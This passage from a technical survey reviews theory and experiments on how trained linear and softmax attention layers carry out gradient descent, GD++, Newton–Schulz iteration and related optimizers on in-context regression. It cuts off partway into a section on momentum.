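Mahankali and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the labels. They prove that, with standard Gaussian inputs and weight vectors, the layer computes one plain gradient step at every global minimum of the training loss. Ahn and colleagues had proved only that one particular set of layer weights is a minimum.

In the proof, the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's weight vector and the ridge solution. The ridge solution needs the inverse of S + σ²I, where σ² is the noise variance, and one layer of linear attention cannot compute an inverse that depends on the prompt. Because no direction is special in this setting, the closest the layer can get to the ridge solution is a multiple of Xᵀy.

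For these distributions, the best multiple is 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²), where d is the number of dimensions. Noise therefore only shortens the step, often by very little. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, noise of variance 1 changes the multiple from 1/61 to 1/62. On Garg and colleagues' noiseless test problem with 40 examples, the same formula implies that the best single layer has an error of 0.34, on a scale where predicting zero scores 1. Their 12-layer network reached 0.0006.

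Changing the targets from linear to nonlinear functions makes little difference to what the layer learns. Mahankali and colleagues allow any family of random functions whose distribution is unchanged by rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the output, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, and only the step size differs from the linear case. For some families that step size is zero. Random quadratic functions, for example, have no linear part on average over Gaussian inputs, so the best layer predicts zero for every query. So finding that a trained layer "does gradient descent on linear regression" is not evidence that its training tasks were linear.

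### Reaching the optimum, and leaving the training distribution

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) that training can reach the optimal weights when the labels have no noise. They study gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on an unlimited supply of prompts. Although the loss is not convex, the weights converge from a suitable small starting point to a global minimum, with the same A as in Ahn and colleagues' theorem.

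The result depends partly on the starting point, which already has zeros in the blocks of the weight matrices that end up at zero. The proof shows that these blocks stay at zero. For less special starting points, the evidence is experimental and comes from training runs like those of von Oswald and colleagues.

Because A is fixed after training, the layer makes predictable errors on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The shrinkage it learned for short prompts remains when the prompt is long. In the example above, a layer trained on 20 examples per prompt and then given a million would still recover only 91% of the first component of w and 16% of the second. Zhang and colleagues bound the error by a term of order 1/M, where M is the number of examples in the test prompt, plus a term of order 1/N², where N is the number in each training prompt, so adding test examples shrinks only the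 first term.

A change in the inputs' covariance hurts the layer's predictions much more. If all the inputs become c times larger, the predictions are off by a factor of c², while least squares is unaffected. If the two variances in the example are swapped, a long prompt gives the layer S/n ≈ diag(0.01, 1), and it outputs about 0.9% of the first component and 16.4 times the second. With long enough prompts, the layer can still handle noisy labels, unusual weight vectors and queries from a different distribution, and for nonlinear targets it comes close to the best linear predictor.

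Training on many covariances doesn't solve the problem, because the layer still learns one fixed matrix. Zhang and colleagues draw a random diagonal covariance for each prompt and prove that gradient flow again reaches a global minimum. When the variances come from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and prompts are very long, every diagonal entry of the learned matrix is 1/3. The layer is then right only along coordinates whose variance is 3, and on average it predicts a third of the true value. The entries are this small because high-variance prompts have the largest labels and so dominate the squared error. Even with unlimited examples in the prompt, the remaining error is a third of what predicting zero would give.

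Deeper networks do better than a single layer. In the same 2023 work, GPT-2-style transformers trained only on inputs with identity covariance still worked on inputs with random covariances, as long as the variances weren't too large. They failed when the researchers multiplied the variances by 4 or 9. Training on random covariances helped, but the networks still did worse than least squares at a factor of 9. These networks must be computing something that a single fixed preconditioner cannot, though it is less general than least squares.

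### Softmax attention

A softmax head outputs a weighted average of values, which doesn't look like a gradient step. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained single softmax layers with different numbers of heads, starting from ordinary random weights. Each prompt had 40 five-dimensional examples, with noise variance 0.1.

Two numbers described each trained head. One, ω, scales the scores, so example i gets a weight proportional to exp(ω xᵢ·x). The other, μ, multiplies the resulting average of the labels. In each head, ω and μ had the same sign. With two heads, training produced one positive head (ω ≈ 0.13, μ ≈ 3.5) and one negative head (ω ≈ −0.13, μ ≈ −3.5). With four heads, one was positive, two together acted as the negative head, and the last was close to zero and had no effect. The overall predictor was nearly the same as with two heads.

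The opposed pair works because exp(z) is close to 1 + z when z is small. To first order, the positive head outputs μ times the average label plus a term proportional to ω. The negative head subtracts the same average label and adds a second copy of the other term, which leaves

(2μω/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)·x

where x̄ is the mean of the prompt's inputs. This is one gradient step on inputs with their mean removed, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. Its step size is 2 × 3.5 × 0.127, or about 0.887. The value that their theory identifies as best is 0.879.

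A single head cannot cancel the average label, so training produces a larger ω, about 0.52, which makes the useful term stand out from that average. At this value the exponential is no longer close to a straight line. The head therefore acts as a kernel smoother, which averages the labels of similar inputs, and its error is higher.

The match with a gradient step is close but never exact. He et al. prove that the difference vanishes as ω goes to zero while μ grows to compensate. Their approximation to the training loss is also lowest in that limit, but training stops before reaching it because the loss is almost flat there. At ω ≈ 0.13 the proven bound is weak, so the main evidence that the approximation is good enough is that the measured error curves lie on top of those for gradient descent. The second-order errors of the two heads also cancel, which improves the approximation. The exponential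 isn't essential. Replacing it with other functions that are approximately linear near zero, such as 1 + tanh(x), gave effective step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01.

Theory for very long prompts supports the same conclusion. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that a softmax layer then trains almost like a linear one, so Zhang and colleagues' convergence result carries over. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, in the limit, even a single softmax head outputs the direction of one gradient step. The paper slightly overstates this result by calling the head "a single step of gradient descent", because the size of the output includes a factor that can vary with the query.

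A practical advantage of softmax is that its weights always sum to one. In He and colleagues' tests, the error of softmax layers trained on prompts of 40 examples kept falling as prompts grew to 100. Linear attention's error began to rise after 40, because its weights had the training length built in. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by each prompt's actual length.

With softmax, what the layer learns still depends on the training covariance. When He and colleagues trained two heads on correlated inputs, the heads again formed an opposed pair, but a full matrix replaced the single number ω. For the covariance they chose, Σ⁻¹ is nonzero only on the diagonal and immediately next to it. The learned matrix also had small entries one place further out, as does the optimal matrix for linear attention with its shrinkage for short prompts. He and colleagues conjecture, but do not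 prove, that these two matrices are the same up to scale.

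## What do deeper linear-attention models learn?

In a one-layer network, any change to the stored inputs comes too late to affect the prediction. In a deeper network, the next layer computes its attention scores from the changed inputs. If the layers update only the labels, L layers perform exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. If they also update the inputs, the network can implement a much faster method called GD++. Training tends to produce GD++ whenever the weights allow it.

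### Layers that update only the labels

Ahn and colleagues restrict the weights so that layer ℓ has a single free matrix A_ℓ and writes only to the label slots. By their Lemma 1, the network then computes

w_{ℓ+1} = w_ℓ − A_ℓ(Sw_ℓ − Xᵀy)/n

starting from w = 0. Each A_ℓ is a fixed preconditioner, but it can differ from layer to layer, which helps even when it is only a step size. Suppose the eigenvalues of S lie between 1 and 9, and ignore the factor 1/n. Two layers with the best common step size, 0.2, leave at most 64% of ŵ missing in any direction. Two layers with step sizes 0.128 and 0.460 leave at most 47%. Those two values reproduce the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 2, and the same trick works at any depth. It is also the best that layers of this kind can do in the worst case, because the filter of L layers has degree L and the √κ limit on Krylov methods applies.

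Ahn and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that when a two-layer model has symmetric matrices and the inputs and weight vectors are standard Gaussian, the training error has a global minimum at which both matrices are diagonal. At this minimum, the model performs gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate.

Their Theorem 3 covers any depth, for inputs with covariance Σ and weight vectors with covariance Σ⁻¹. It proves that, among networks in which every A_ℓ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, some have a training gradient arbitrarily close to zero. But the gradient is also zero at saddle points and poor local minima, so such a network may not be a good one. The loss can also have several critical points, so training may reach a different network.

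The evidence that training reaches this critical point is experimental. Ahn and colleagues trained three layers on prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions. The covariance Σ had eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 along random directions. They multiplied each learned matrix on both sides by the square root of Σ, which turns any multiple of Σ⁻¹ into a multiple of the identity. They then measured the distance from the result to the nearest multiple of the identity, relative to the result's size. Averaged over five runs, this distance fell towards zero in all three layers. Without the rescaling, the learned matrices stayed as far from multiples of the identity as they were at the start, so the network had not learned plain gradient descent. The loss also came close to zero, the lowest possible value, so this critical point is probably a global minimum.

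### Looped models and chain of thought

A looped transformer applies the same layer L times, so it has only one matrix A to learn. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues prove in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) that, with enough examples per prompt, every global minimum has A close to Σ⁻¹ and performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Their setup lets the layer update only the labels, which rules out GD++. The number of examples the proof requires contains a factor of 2⁴ᴸ and is about 655 million for ten dimensions and two loops. In their experiments, training found nearly the same solution with far shorter prompts, even with fewer examples than dimensions.

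For inputs with identity covariance, Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that gradient flow on A gets close to this minimum, which they describe as the first such proof for more than one layer. The loss is not convex, but they show that until it is small, its squared gradient norm is at least a sixteenth of the loss raised to the power (2L − 1)/L, so training can't stall at a critical point where the loss is still large.

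Looped models trained with 2 or 5 loops also kept reducing their error when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for many more, both on the training distribution and on inputs with a different covariance. But the single layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained diverged when they repeated it at full strength. The training loss probably explains the difference. With L loops, the loss depends on the factor by which one step multiplies the error, raised to the power 2L. Prompts on which that factor exceeds 1 therefore add much more to a looped model's loss, which pushes training toward a safer step size.

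The looped model still has the stability limit of gradient descent. If it was trained on inputs with variance 1, so that A is close to the identity, it diverges on long prompts whose inputs have a variance above 2 in some direction, and extra loops make the error worse.

Chain of thought is another way to get many steps from one layer. The model writes an intermediate result as a new token, then reads it on its next run. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* reserves part of each token for the weight vector w and trains the model to output w rather than the label of a query. A trained layer that generates intermediate tokens takes many gradient steps and recovers w almost exactly, whereas the best single layer without them takes only one step.

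However, the model here learns to imitate gradient descent. Its training sequences contain the algorithm's successive weight vectors, computed beforehand with a fixed step size, and it learns to predict each one from those before it. This shows that a linear-attention layer can learn gradient descent from worked examples, but not which method a network would find if its training data contained only the answers.

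### How GD++ works

When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear-attention networks with several layers and let them update the inputs, the networks did better than the same number of steps of gradient descent. A modified method, which they named GD++, matched them closely. In every layer, GD++ makes two changes to each token, both computed from the values that enter the layer:

- The input changes from xⱼ to xⱼ − γSxⱼ, where S is the Gram matrix of the current inputs.
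- The label changes from yⱼ to yⱼ − η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ), which is the usual gradient step.

In GD++, one attention head can both take the gradient descent step and transform the inputs. The value matrix in the one-layer construction sets the input part of each token to zero. For GD++, the value matrix keeps that part, and the matrix P multiplies it by −γ.

Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the first change multiplies every input by 1 − γλ. The eigenvalue becomes

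λ(1 − γλ)²

Large eigenvalues shrink proportionally more than small ones, so the problem becomes better conditioned. With γ = 1/(3λmax), the largest eigenvalue falls to 4/9 of its value while a very small one barely changes, so κ falls by a factor of almost 2.25. The query shrinks by the same factors as the examples, so the network still predicts the label of the original query. After L layers, the fraction of ŵ still missing in a given direction is the product of each layer's 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue entering that layer.

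The coefficient γ can't be too large. If γλ = 1, the direction disappears from the inputs, and later layers can't extract any more information about it. In a two-layer looped model trained on prompts of 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues found γ = 0.099. This is just below 0.1, the value above which they found that condition numbers rise steeply on the same prompts.

The middle columns of the table below give the largest fraction of ŵ still missing in any direction when the eigenvalues of S lie between 1 and 9. For GD++, η is 1/λmax and γ is η/3, with λmax updated at each layer.

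| Layers | Labels only, one step size | Labels only, separate step sizes | GD++ | κ entering the last GD++ layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.062 | 0.0064 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.031 | 0.00002 | 1.003 |

With these constants, GD++ is slower at first because its early layers mostly prepare the inputs. It overtakes the best label-only method at the fourth layer because the degree of its polynomial filter grows faster. Each layer replaces the Gram matrix S with S(I − γS)², a cubic in S, so the Gram matrix's degree in the original S triples with each layer. The filter of L layers therefore has degree 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ᴸ⁻¹ = (3ᴸ − 1)/2. Three layers give degree 13 and five give 121, compared with 3 and 5 when only the labels change.

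### Does training find GD++?

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on the same kind of prompts they had used for a single layer. A looped model with two passes matched GD++ with a single tuned pair of η and γ, and weights halfway between the trained and hand-built ones had the same loss. To match a model with five separate layers, GD++ needed a different pair for each layer, ten numbers in all. With those, it agreed with the model almost perfectly, and the loss was close to zero. Early in training, both models also resembled plain gradient descent, but by the end GD++ was a much better fit.

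The evidence is somewhat weaker for the five-layer model. Averaging its weights with the hand-built ones raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to scale factors that can move between layers without changing the output, which they had no method to remove. The model also matched the reference method less closely on inputs far from the training range. In those tests they clipped every token value to between −10 and 10 in both the network and the reference method, which limited how far apart the two losses could get.

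In Theorem 4, Ahn and colleagues extend their theory to this case by letting each layer also multiply its update of the inputs by a matrix B_ℓ. They find near-critical points where every A_ℓ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹ and every B_ℓ is a multiple of the identity. When Σ is the identity, the resulting algorithm is GD++. The limitations of Theorem 3 also apply, and the restricted weights prevent labels from influencing inputs.

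The matching experiment used three layers, trained on prompts with ten examples in five dimensions and the same covariance eigenvalues as before. The learned matrices approached the predicted form, except that the third layer's B has no effect because no later layer uses the inputs it updates. The A matrices also grew from layer to layer. GD++ would produce this pattern because the inputs shrink as they move through the network, so later layers need larger steps to have the same effect. In the table's example, η has to grow by a factor of 2.25 per layer.

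### How many layers GD++ needs

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove that GD++ with suitable step sizes reaches relative error ε in a number of layers of order

log κ + log log(1/ε)

This is the same order as Newton–Schulz iteration. (They print κ as the smallest eigenvalue divided by the largest, which is inverted.) With the constants used in the table, GD++ takes 10 layers to reduce the error by a factor of a million at κ = 100, the same number of steps as Newton–Schulz takes when it starts from the best multiple of the identity. When κ is large, increasing it tenfold adds about three layers.

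The theorem shows that good step sizes exist, but not that training finds them. Also, a trained network's step sizes are part of its weights, so the same ones have to work for every prompt, including those with an unusually large or small λmax.

In a second theorem, Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that in any linear-attention network of this type, whatever its weights, the prediction after every layer is linear in the query. So every layer has a corresponding weight vector, even in a network with random weights that learns nothing. Finding a sequence of weight vectors inside a linear-attention model is therefore no evidence that the model runs an optimizer.

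### When the noise level varies

The filter of GD++ depends only on the inputs, so it cannot adapt when the amount of label noise differs from prompt to prompt. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained networks on this harder problem, using prompts of 20 examples in ten dimensions. They drew each prompt's noise level uniformly between zero and a maximum.

They start from a simplified layer in which all the weight matrices are diagonal. Four numbers then describe everything that it does. Two of them are the γ and η of GD++, up to sign. The other two let the labels influence the update:

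- One rescales each label by an amount that depends on the sum of all the squared labels. Noisy labels tend to be larger, so a negative coefficient shrinks the prediction more on noisy prompts. Ridge regression does much the same. With many examples and standard Gaussian inputs, it multiplies the least-squares answer by about n/(n + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance.
- The other adds a multiple of the labels' correlation with the inputs to the inputs themselves. In a simplified two-layer calculation, this makes the next gradient step shorter when least squares leaves large residuals, which works like stopping early on noisy data.

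The second term also creates an extra vector that accumulates gradients over the layers and feeds into the weight vector, like the velocity in momentum. The resemblance is loose because the coefficients are matrices that depend on the prompt, rather than momentum's two constants. Unlike with GD++, the predictions are also not linear in the labels.

These terms made a clear difference. Networks restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed noise level for all prompts, and adding layers didn't help. Networks with all four numbers did as well as those with full weight matrices when noise was uniform. With at least five layers, both kinds of network matched or beat a ridge regression that estimated each prompt's noise from its residuals, even after the researchers tuned two extra parameters of that estimate for each task.

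When the training noise had only two possible levels, 1 and 3, the full matrices gave lower error than the diagonal ones at those levels but higher error at levels absent from training. The comparison with GD++ shows that the two extra terms matter for performance. But the interpretation of these terms as noise-dependent shrinkage and step size comes from the simplified calculations, and nobody tested it by altering the terms one at a time in a trained seven-layer network.

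### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The most detailed study of a trained multilayer network comes from Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained linear-attention networks to fill in a hidden block of a matrix:

| | First 18 columns | Last 2 columns |
|---|---|---|
| First 18 rows | A | C |
| Last 2 rows | B | D (hidden) |

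Each row is a token. We can read the first 18 rows as examples, with inputs in A and two labels each in C. The last two rows are then queries, with inputs in B and hidden answers in D. The whole matrix has rank 10, so least squares recovers D exactly when there is no noise. The task is thus linear regression in another form, although Lutz and colleagues never present it to the network as regression.

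The problems were badly conditioned. The matrix had a condition number of around 1,000. The eigenvalues of its Gram matrix are the squares of the original matrix's singular values, so κ for the regression problem was around a million. Half the prompts contained noise with variance 0.01. Training used 20,000 batches of 1,024 new prompts.

Lutz and colleagues then simplified the trained weights in stages and checked the loss as they went. Pruning each layer from eight heads to one made little difference. In the remaining head, the product of the key and query matrices was nearly diagonal, as was the product of the value and output matrices. They set small entries to zero and replaced the others with a few shared values. Three numbers per layer were left, and only two products of these affect the result. The simplified layer is a two-line update that they call EAGLE:

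- The inputs, A and B, change to A − γAAᵀA and B − γBAᵀA.
- The labels, C and D, change to C − ηAAᵀC and D − ηBAᵀC.

D starts at zero and ends up as the negative of the prediction. This is GD++, with two labels per token instead of one. (Lutz and colleagues use the letters γ and η the other way round.)

They compared the trained network's hidden states with those of EAGLE over four layers. Averaged over ten training runs, the squared difference per entry was at most 6 × 10⁻⁴. Their sampling formula implies that the starting matrix's entries have a mean square of about 0.1, so the discrepancy is around half a percent of that. The relative error may be larger in later layers, where the inputs have shrunk. This is still better evidence than matching outputs, because the algorithm comes directly from the weights and predicts every intermediate state. With only one linear head per layer, the network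 also has few other ways to compute its answer.

The same update also appeared in two restricted settings. In the first, each head had access only to the part of A and B stored on its own machine. The heads learned to share just their updates to C and D, and each machine improved the conditioning of its own data. In the second, Lutz and colleagues limited the keys and queries to 5 dimensions instead of 20. The layers applied the update to what looked like a random 5-dimensional projection of the data. The weights matched the theory less closely in this setting, since two blocks that should have been equal up to sign and scale differed by 28%.

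### What the speed guarantee covers

Lutz and colleagues prove that EAGLE is a second-order method, with the same dependence on κ and ε as in Vladymyrov and colleagues' theorem. In their proof, κ falls by at least a constant factor per layer until it is below 2, and then κ − 1 roughly squares at each layer. In the notation used here, the proof uses γ = 1/3 and η = 1 in units of 1/λmax, the same constants as in the earlier table. (Their paper swaps the two letters, so it prints η = 1/3 and γ = 1.) In the trained network, γ was about 1 and η was about 1.9.

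The units also differ. The proof's values are relative to the λmax of the prompt itself, while the trained values are relative to the largest λmax in a typical training batch, because the weights can't change with the prompt. For a prompt whose λmax is a third of that maximum, the effective values are γ = 1/3 and η = 0.63, and only γ matches the proof. No prompt can match both, because the ratio of η to γ is 3 in the proof and about 1.9 in the network.

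With η at 0.63, each layer leaves 37% of the error even when the inputs are perfectly conditioned. So the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, as in gradient descent on a very easy problem, and the number of correct digits doesn't double with each layer.

The result is even worse for a prompt at the batch maximum. In its top direction, the first layer changes the missing fraction from 1 to 1 − 1.9 = −0.9 and also removes that direction from the inputs, so no later layer can correct the overshoot. Lutz and colleagues did see occasional spikes in the training loss, which they attribute to the learned solver failing to converge on prompts with an unusually large λmax.

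So the guarantee applies to the extracted update once its constants are reset and each problem is normalised separately, not to the trained network. The speed tests didn't use the trained network either. EAGLE ran as a standalone program, mostly on 240 × 240 matrices, with λmax estimated for each one. It needed about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient when the condition number of A was 10,000.

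In another test, Lutz and colleagues varied the ratio of the two constants over a range that includes the trained value and found little effect on the best accuracy within 200 iterations. But a method that leaves 37% of the error at each iteration also gets very accurate in 200 iterations, so this test doesn't show whether the network is second-order. Testing four layers can't show this either, because even with the proof's constants, they would reduce κ from a million to only about 40,000, and the fast phase would not have begun.

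### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Researchers disagree about what to call this algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues named it GD++, treating it as a variant of gradient descent, and Ahn and colleagues describe it as a gradient method that also transforms the inputs. Vladymyrov and colleagues call it second-order. Lutz and colleagues reject the name GD++ and describe the algorithm as a Newton–Schulz loop wrapped around a direct prediction.

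The arithmetic is the same in each case, and writing it in terms of the original S settles most of the dispute. Layer ℓ changes the weight vector by

w_{ℓ+1} = w_ℓ − P_ℓ(Sw_ℓ − Xᵀy)

where P_ℓ is η_ℓ times the product of (I − γₖSₖ)² over all earlier layers k, and Sₖ is the Gram matrix that enters layer k. This is preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner computed from the prompt. As the conditioning improves, P_ℓ approaches S⁻¹ if η has the right size, and the step becomes a Newton step. In the earlier example with eigenvalues between 1 and 9, S⁻¹ has the value 1 in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. The value of P_ℓ there is 0.11 in the first layer, the same as a plain gradient step. It then rises to 0.23, 0.44, 0.73, 0.94 and 0.997.

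The link to Newton–Schulz is real too, though it isn't the iteration M ← 2M − MSM. With the proof's constants, and with the inputs rescaled after each layer to keep their largest singular value at 1, the input update becomes

X ← ½X(3I − XᵀX)

This is a related Newton–Schulz iteration that drives all the nonzero singular values of X to 1. Lutz and colleagues describe it as matrix inversion, but the inverse S⁻¹ appears only in the combined effect of the layers on the prediction, and no part of the network holds an estimate of it.

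Lutz and colleagues object to the gradient descent reading for two reasons. First, it treats the conditioning as a separate phase before a single gradient step, whereas the trained network does both in every layer. The formula for P_ℓ allows for this. Second, gradient descent searches for a parameter, and the network is trained without any information that a parameter exists. But they also give a version of EAGLE that explicitly updates a weight vector w, and prove that its predictions match the original's at every step. No test of the predictions could therefore show whether the network is searching for w.

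"Preconditioned gradient descent" can refer to two different algorithms. In Ahn and colleagues' Theorem 3, the preconditioner is fixed and each layer adds one to the degree of the filter. In GD++, the preconditioner depends on the prompt and each layer roughly triples the degree, so GD++ needs far fewer layers on badly conditioned prompts.

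## Which other optimizers can be built into a transformer's weights?

Linear attention only multiplies and adds, which is enough for gradient descent and GD++. Other optimizers may also need to divide, copy a result from one token to another, or apply a nonlinear function such as the logistic function. A standard transformer can do these things, at least approximately. Showing that trained networks use a given construction still requires separate evidence from those networks.

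### Regression one example at a time

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* breaks regression into four operations, each of which takes one layer of a standard transformer:

- mov copies part of one token's vector into a later token.
- mul multiplies two vectors or matrices that sit in the same token.
- aff adds linear combinations of two parts of a token.
- div divides part of a token by the size of one of its entries.

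Attention does the copying. The multiplication happens in the MLP and relies on the curvature of its activation function, GeLU, near zero:

√(π/2) · (GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y)) ≈ xy

The left side is 0.0099 instead of 0.01 for x = y = 0.1, but 0.34 instead of 1 for x = y = 1. The layer therefore has to shrink its numbers before multiplying and scale the result back up. Division uses layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a token's vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

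With these operations, a fixed number of layers can take one gradient step on one example. The layers compute w·x, subtract the label, multiply x by the result, and add a multiple of that to w. The width (the length of each token's vector) only has to grow in proportion to the dimension d, but a pass over n examples takes a number of layers proportional to n. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues, described earlier, uses all the examples in one layer.

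The second construction computes ridge regression with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a symmetric matrix A when one more example x arrives:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

If A starts as ρI, where ρ is the ridge penalty, the result after all the examples is exactly (S + ρI)⁻¹. For example, in one dimension with ρ = 1 and x = 2, the formula gives 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, which equals 1/(1 + 4). The width grows with d² because a token has to hold the whole inverse. The recipe for one example has 14 operations, each taking one layer, and uses about 1,300 slots per token for 20 dimensions.

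Akyürek and colleagues also trained networks, with up to 16 layers, on prompts of 40 examples. With noiseless labels, the networks' predictions were very close to those of least squares. With noisy labels, they were closest to those of ridge regression with the right penalty for the noise. But 16 layers are too few to run either construction through more than a handful of examples, so the trained networks must have reached these answers in some other way.

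### Newton–Schulz with one layer per iteration

The first construction of Newton–Schulz iteration, published in 2023, used 13 layers per iteration. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, call it sub-optimal and note that it came from a general template for making a transformer imitate a computer with memory and instructions. Ma, Gao and Ng (2025), in *NLAFormer*, calculate that multiplying two square matrices with this template takes 10 layers.

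Fu and colleagues need only one layer per iteration, plus three to set up the starting matrix αS and five to read out the prediction, so k iterations take k + 8 layers (Theorem 5.1). The width is proportional to d, even though the estimate of S⁻¹ has d² entries, because no token holds the whole matrix. If T is the current estimate, the token for example j holds xⱼ in its lower half and Txⱼ in its upper half. Together, the tokens determine how T acts on the span of the xⱼ.

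One layer then replaces T with 2T − TST:

1. Token t forms the query −(n/2)xₜ from its lower half. Every token j forms the key Txⱼ and the value Txⱼ from its upper half.
2. Attention multiplies each value by its score and divides the sum by n. The result is −½ Σⱼ Txⱼ(Txⱼ·xₜ), which equals −½TSTxₜ because Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ = S.
3. The residual stream adds this to the upper half, which becomes (T − ½TST)xₜ.
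4. The MLP doubles the upper half, which becomes (2T − TST)xₜ.

For instance, four one-dimensional examples with x = 1 give S = 4. If T = 0.1, each score is −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. Each score times its value is −0.02, and so is the average. The upper half therefore goes from 0.1 to 0.08, and doubling gives 0.16, which is the first step of the earlier example that inverted 4.

The attention in this proof uses ReLU instead of softmax. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so the construction uses two heads with opposite scores, a and −a. Subtracting the second head's term from the first recovers the original score, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. Fu and colleagues print the same value matrix for both heads, which adds the two terms and gives |a|. In the example, T would then go from 0.1 to 0.24 and then to 0.71 instead of settling at 0.25. Flipping the sign of the second head's value matrix fixes the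 error, and the theorem holds.

The proof also requires full attention, in which every token can attend to every other. In the GPT-2-style networks that Fu and colleagues trained, a token can't attend to later ones, so each token would sum over a different set of examples and there would be no common S. Like the step sizes in GD++, the constant α is fixed in the weights, so a prompt with an unusually large λmax can make the iteration diverge.

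At κ = 100, this starting matrix needs 18 iterations to reduce the error a million-fold, so the construction has 26 layers. The version that uses 13 layers per iteration would need 234 for the iterations alone. With this construction, a 12-layer network has room for only four iterations, but Fu and colleagues match their trained 12-layer network to about 21, so that network isn't implementing this construction.

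Giannou and colleagues get a similar result with linear attention. Each iteration takes two layers for a general matrix and one for a symmetric matrix such as S. Regression with T iterations takes T + 3 layers, with two heads per layer and a width of 4d + 3. The prompt has to contain identity matrices alongside the data.

Giannou and colleagues then trained linear-attention models with one to six layers on prompts of 50 ten-dimensional examples. The models' predictions fell between those of Newton–Schulz and a third-order version, which cubes the error matrix I − MS at each iteration instead of squaring it. They explain this by polynomial degree. Two layers of linear attention can raise a symmetric matrix to at most the ninth power, while two Newton–Schulz iterations reach the seventh and two third-order iterations reach the seventeenth. But this limit applies to anything a linear-attention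 model computes, including GD++, so the result is weak evidence for Newton–Schulz specifically.

### Newton's method and gradient descent for classification

In logistic regression, the labels are +1 or −1, and the model assigns the label +1 probability 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). The loss is not quadratic, so its Hessian changes with w. Newton's method therefore needs several steps and has to invert a new matrix at each one.

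The construction by Giannou and colleagues combines linear attention with ReLU MLPs. For each Newton step:

1. MLPs approximate the probability for each example, and attention assembles the gradient g and the Hessian H.
2. Newton–Schulz iterations invert H, at two layers each.
3. An MLP approximates the step length, 2√μ/(2√μ + √(gᵀH⁻¹g)), where μ is the strength of the penalty on the size of w.
4. The network moves w by the step length times −H⁻¹g.

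One step takes 11 + 2k layers, where k is the number of Newton–Schulz iterations. For an error of at most ε per step, k is at most

2 log κ + log log((1 + μ)³/(ε²μ²))

where κ is the worst condition number of the Hessian. With ε = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the value in their experiments, k is at most 8 and a Newton step takes up to 27 layers. The number of Newton steps needed also grows only like log log(1/ε).

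This construction is too wide for anyone to train. The bound on its width grows in proportion to d/ε⁴ and also contains a high power of 1/μ. For the same ε and μ, it exceeds 10¹⁶ times d, leaving out an unspecified constant. The distance from the final answer to the true optimum is only guaranteed to be of order √ε, so halving that distance multiplies the width bound by 256. Part of this width comes from the square root in the step length, because a square root is extremely steep near zero and gᵀH⁻¹g approaches zero as the method converges. A cleverer construction might need far less width.

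Giannou and colleagues also trained transformers to output the solution that Newton's method finds, on prompts of 26 five-dimensional examples. The trained networks closely approximated that solution with far fewer layers than the construction needs. Because the training target was the solution itself, the networks may have learned to approximate it without taking Newton steps.

Softmax attention is a natural fit for a simpler optimizer. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, use the exponential loss Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ), where zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. Normalized gradient descent divides the gradient by the loss, which gives the step

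w ← w + η Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(−w·zᵢ) / Σᵣ exp(−w·zᵣ)

The aᵢ are the weights of a softmax head whose query is −w and whose keys are the zᵢ. L softmax layers therefore perform L steps exactly, whereas on linear regression a softmax layer can only approximate a gradient step. If w·z is 2 for one example and 0 for another, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the step mostly follows the example that the current w classifies less confidently. When a linear boundary can separate the two classes, w converges in direction to the boundary with the largest margin to the nearest examples.

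Zhang and Cao prove that training can find this layer when the layer is trained to reproduce one step of plain gradient descent. They then apply the trained layer repeatedly. The layer learns normalized gradient descent instead of the plain version, presumably because softmax weights always sum to one. Like the chain-of-thought result, this shows only that a layer can learn the step from a demonstration.

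### Momentum and conjugate gradient

Momentum needs a record of the previous move. Dutta and Sra (2024), in *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers*, add one to linear attention. Their network, a Memformer, has a memory register R that passes from layer to layer:

R_ℓ = (attention output of layer ℓ) + γ_ℓ R_{ℓ−1}

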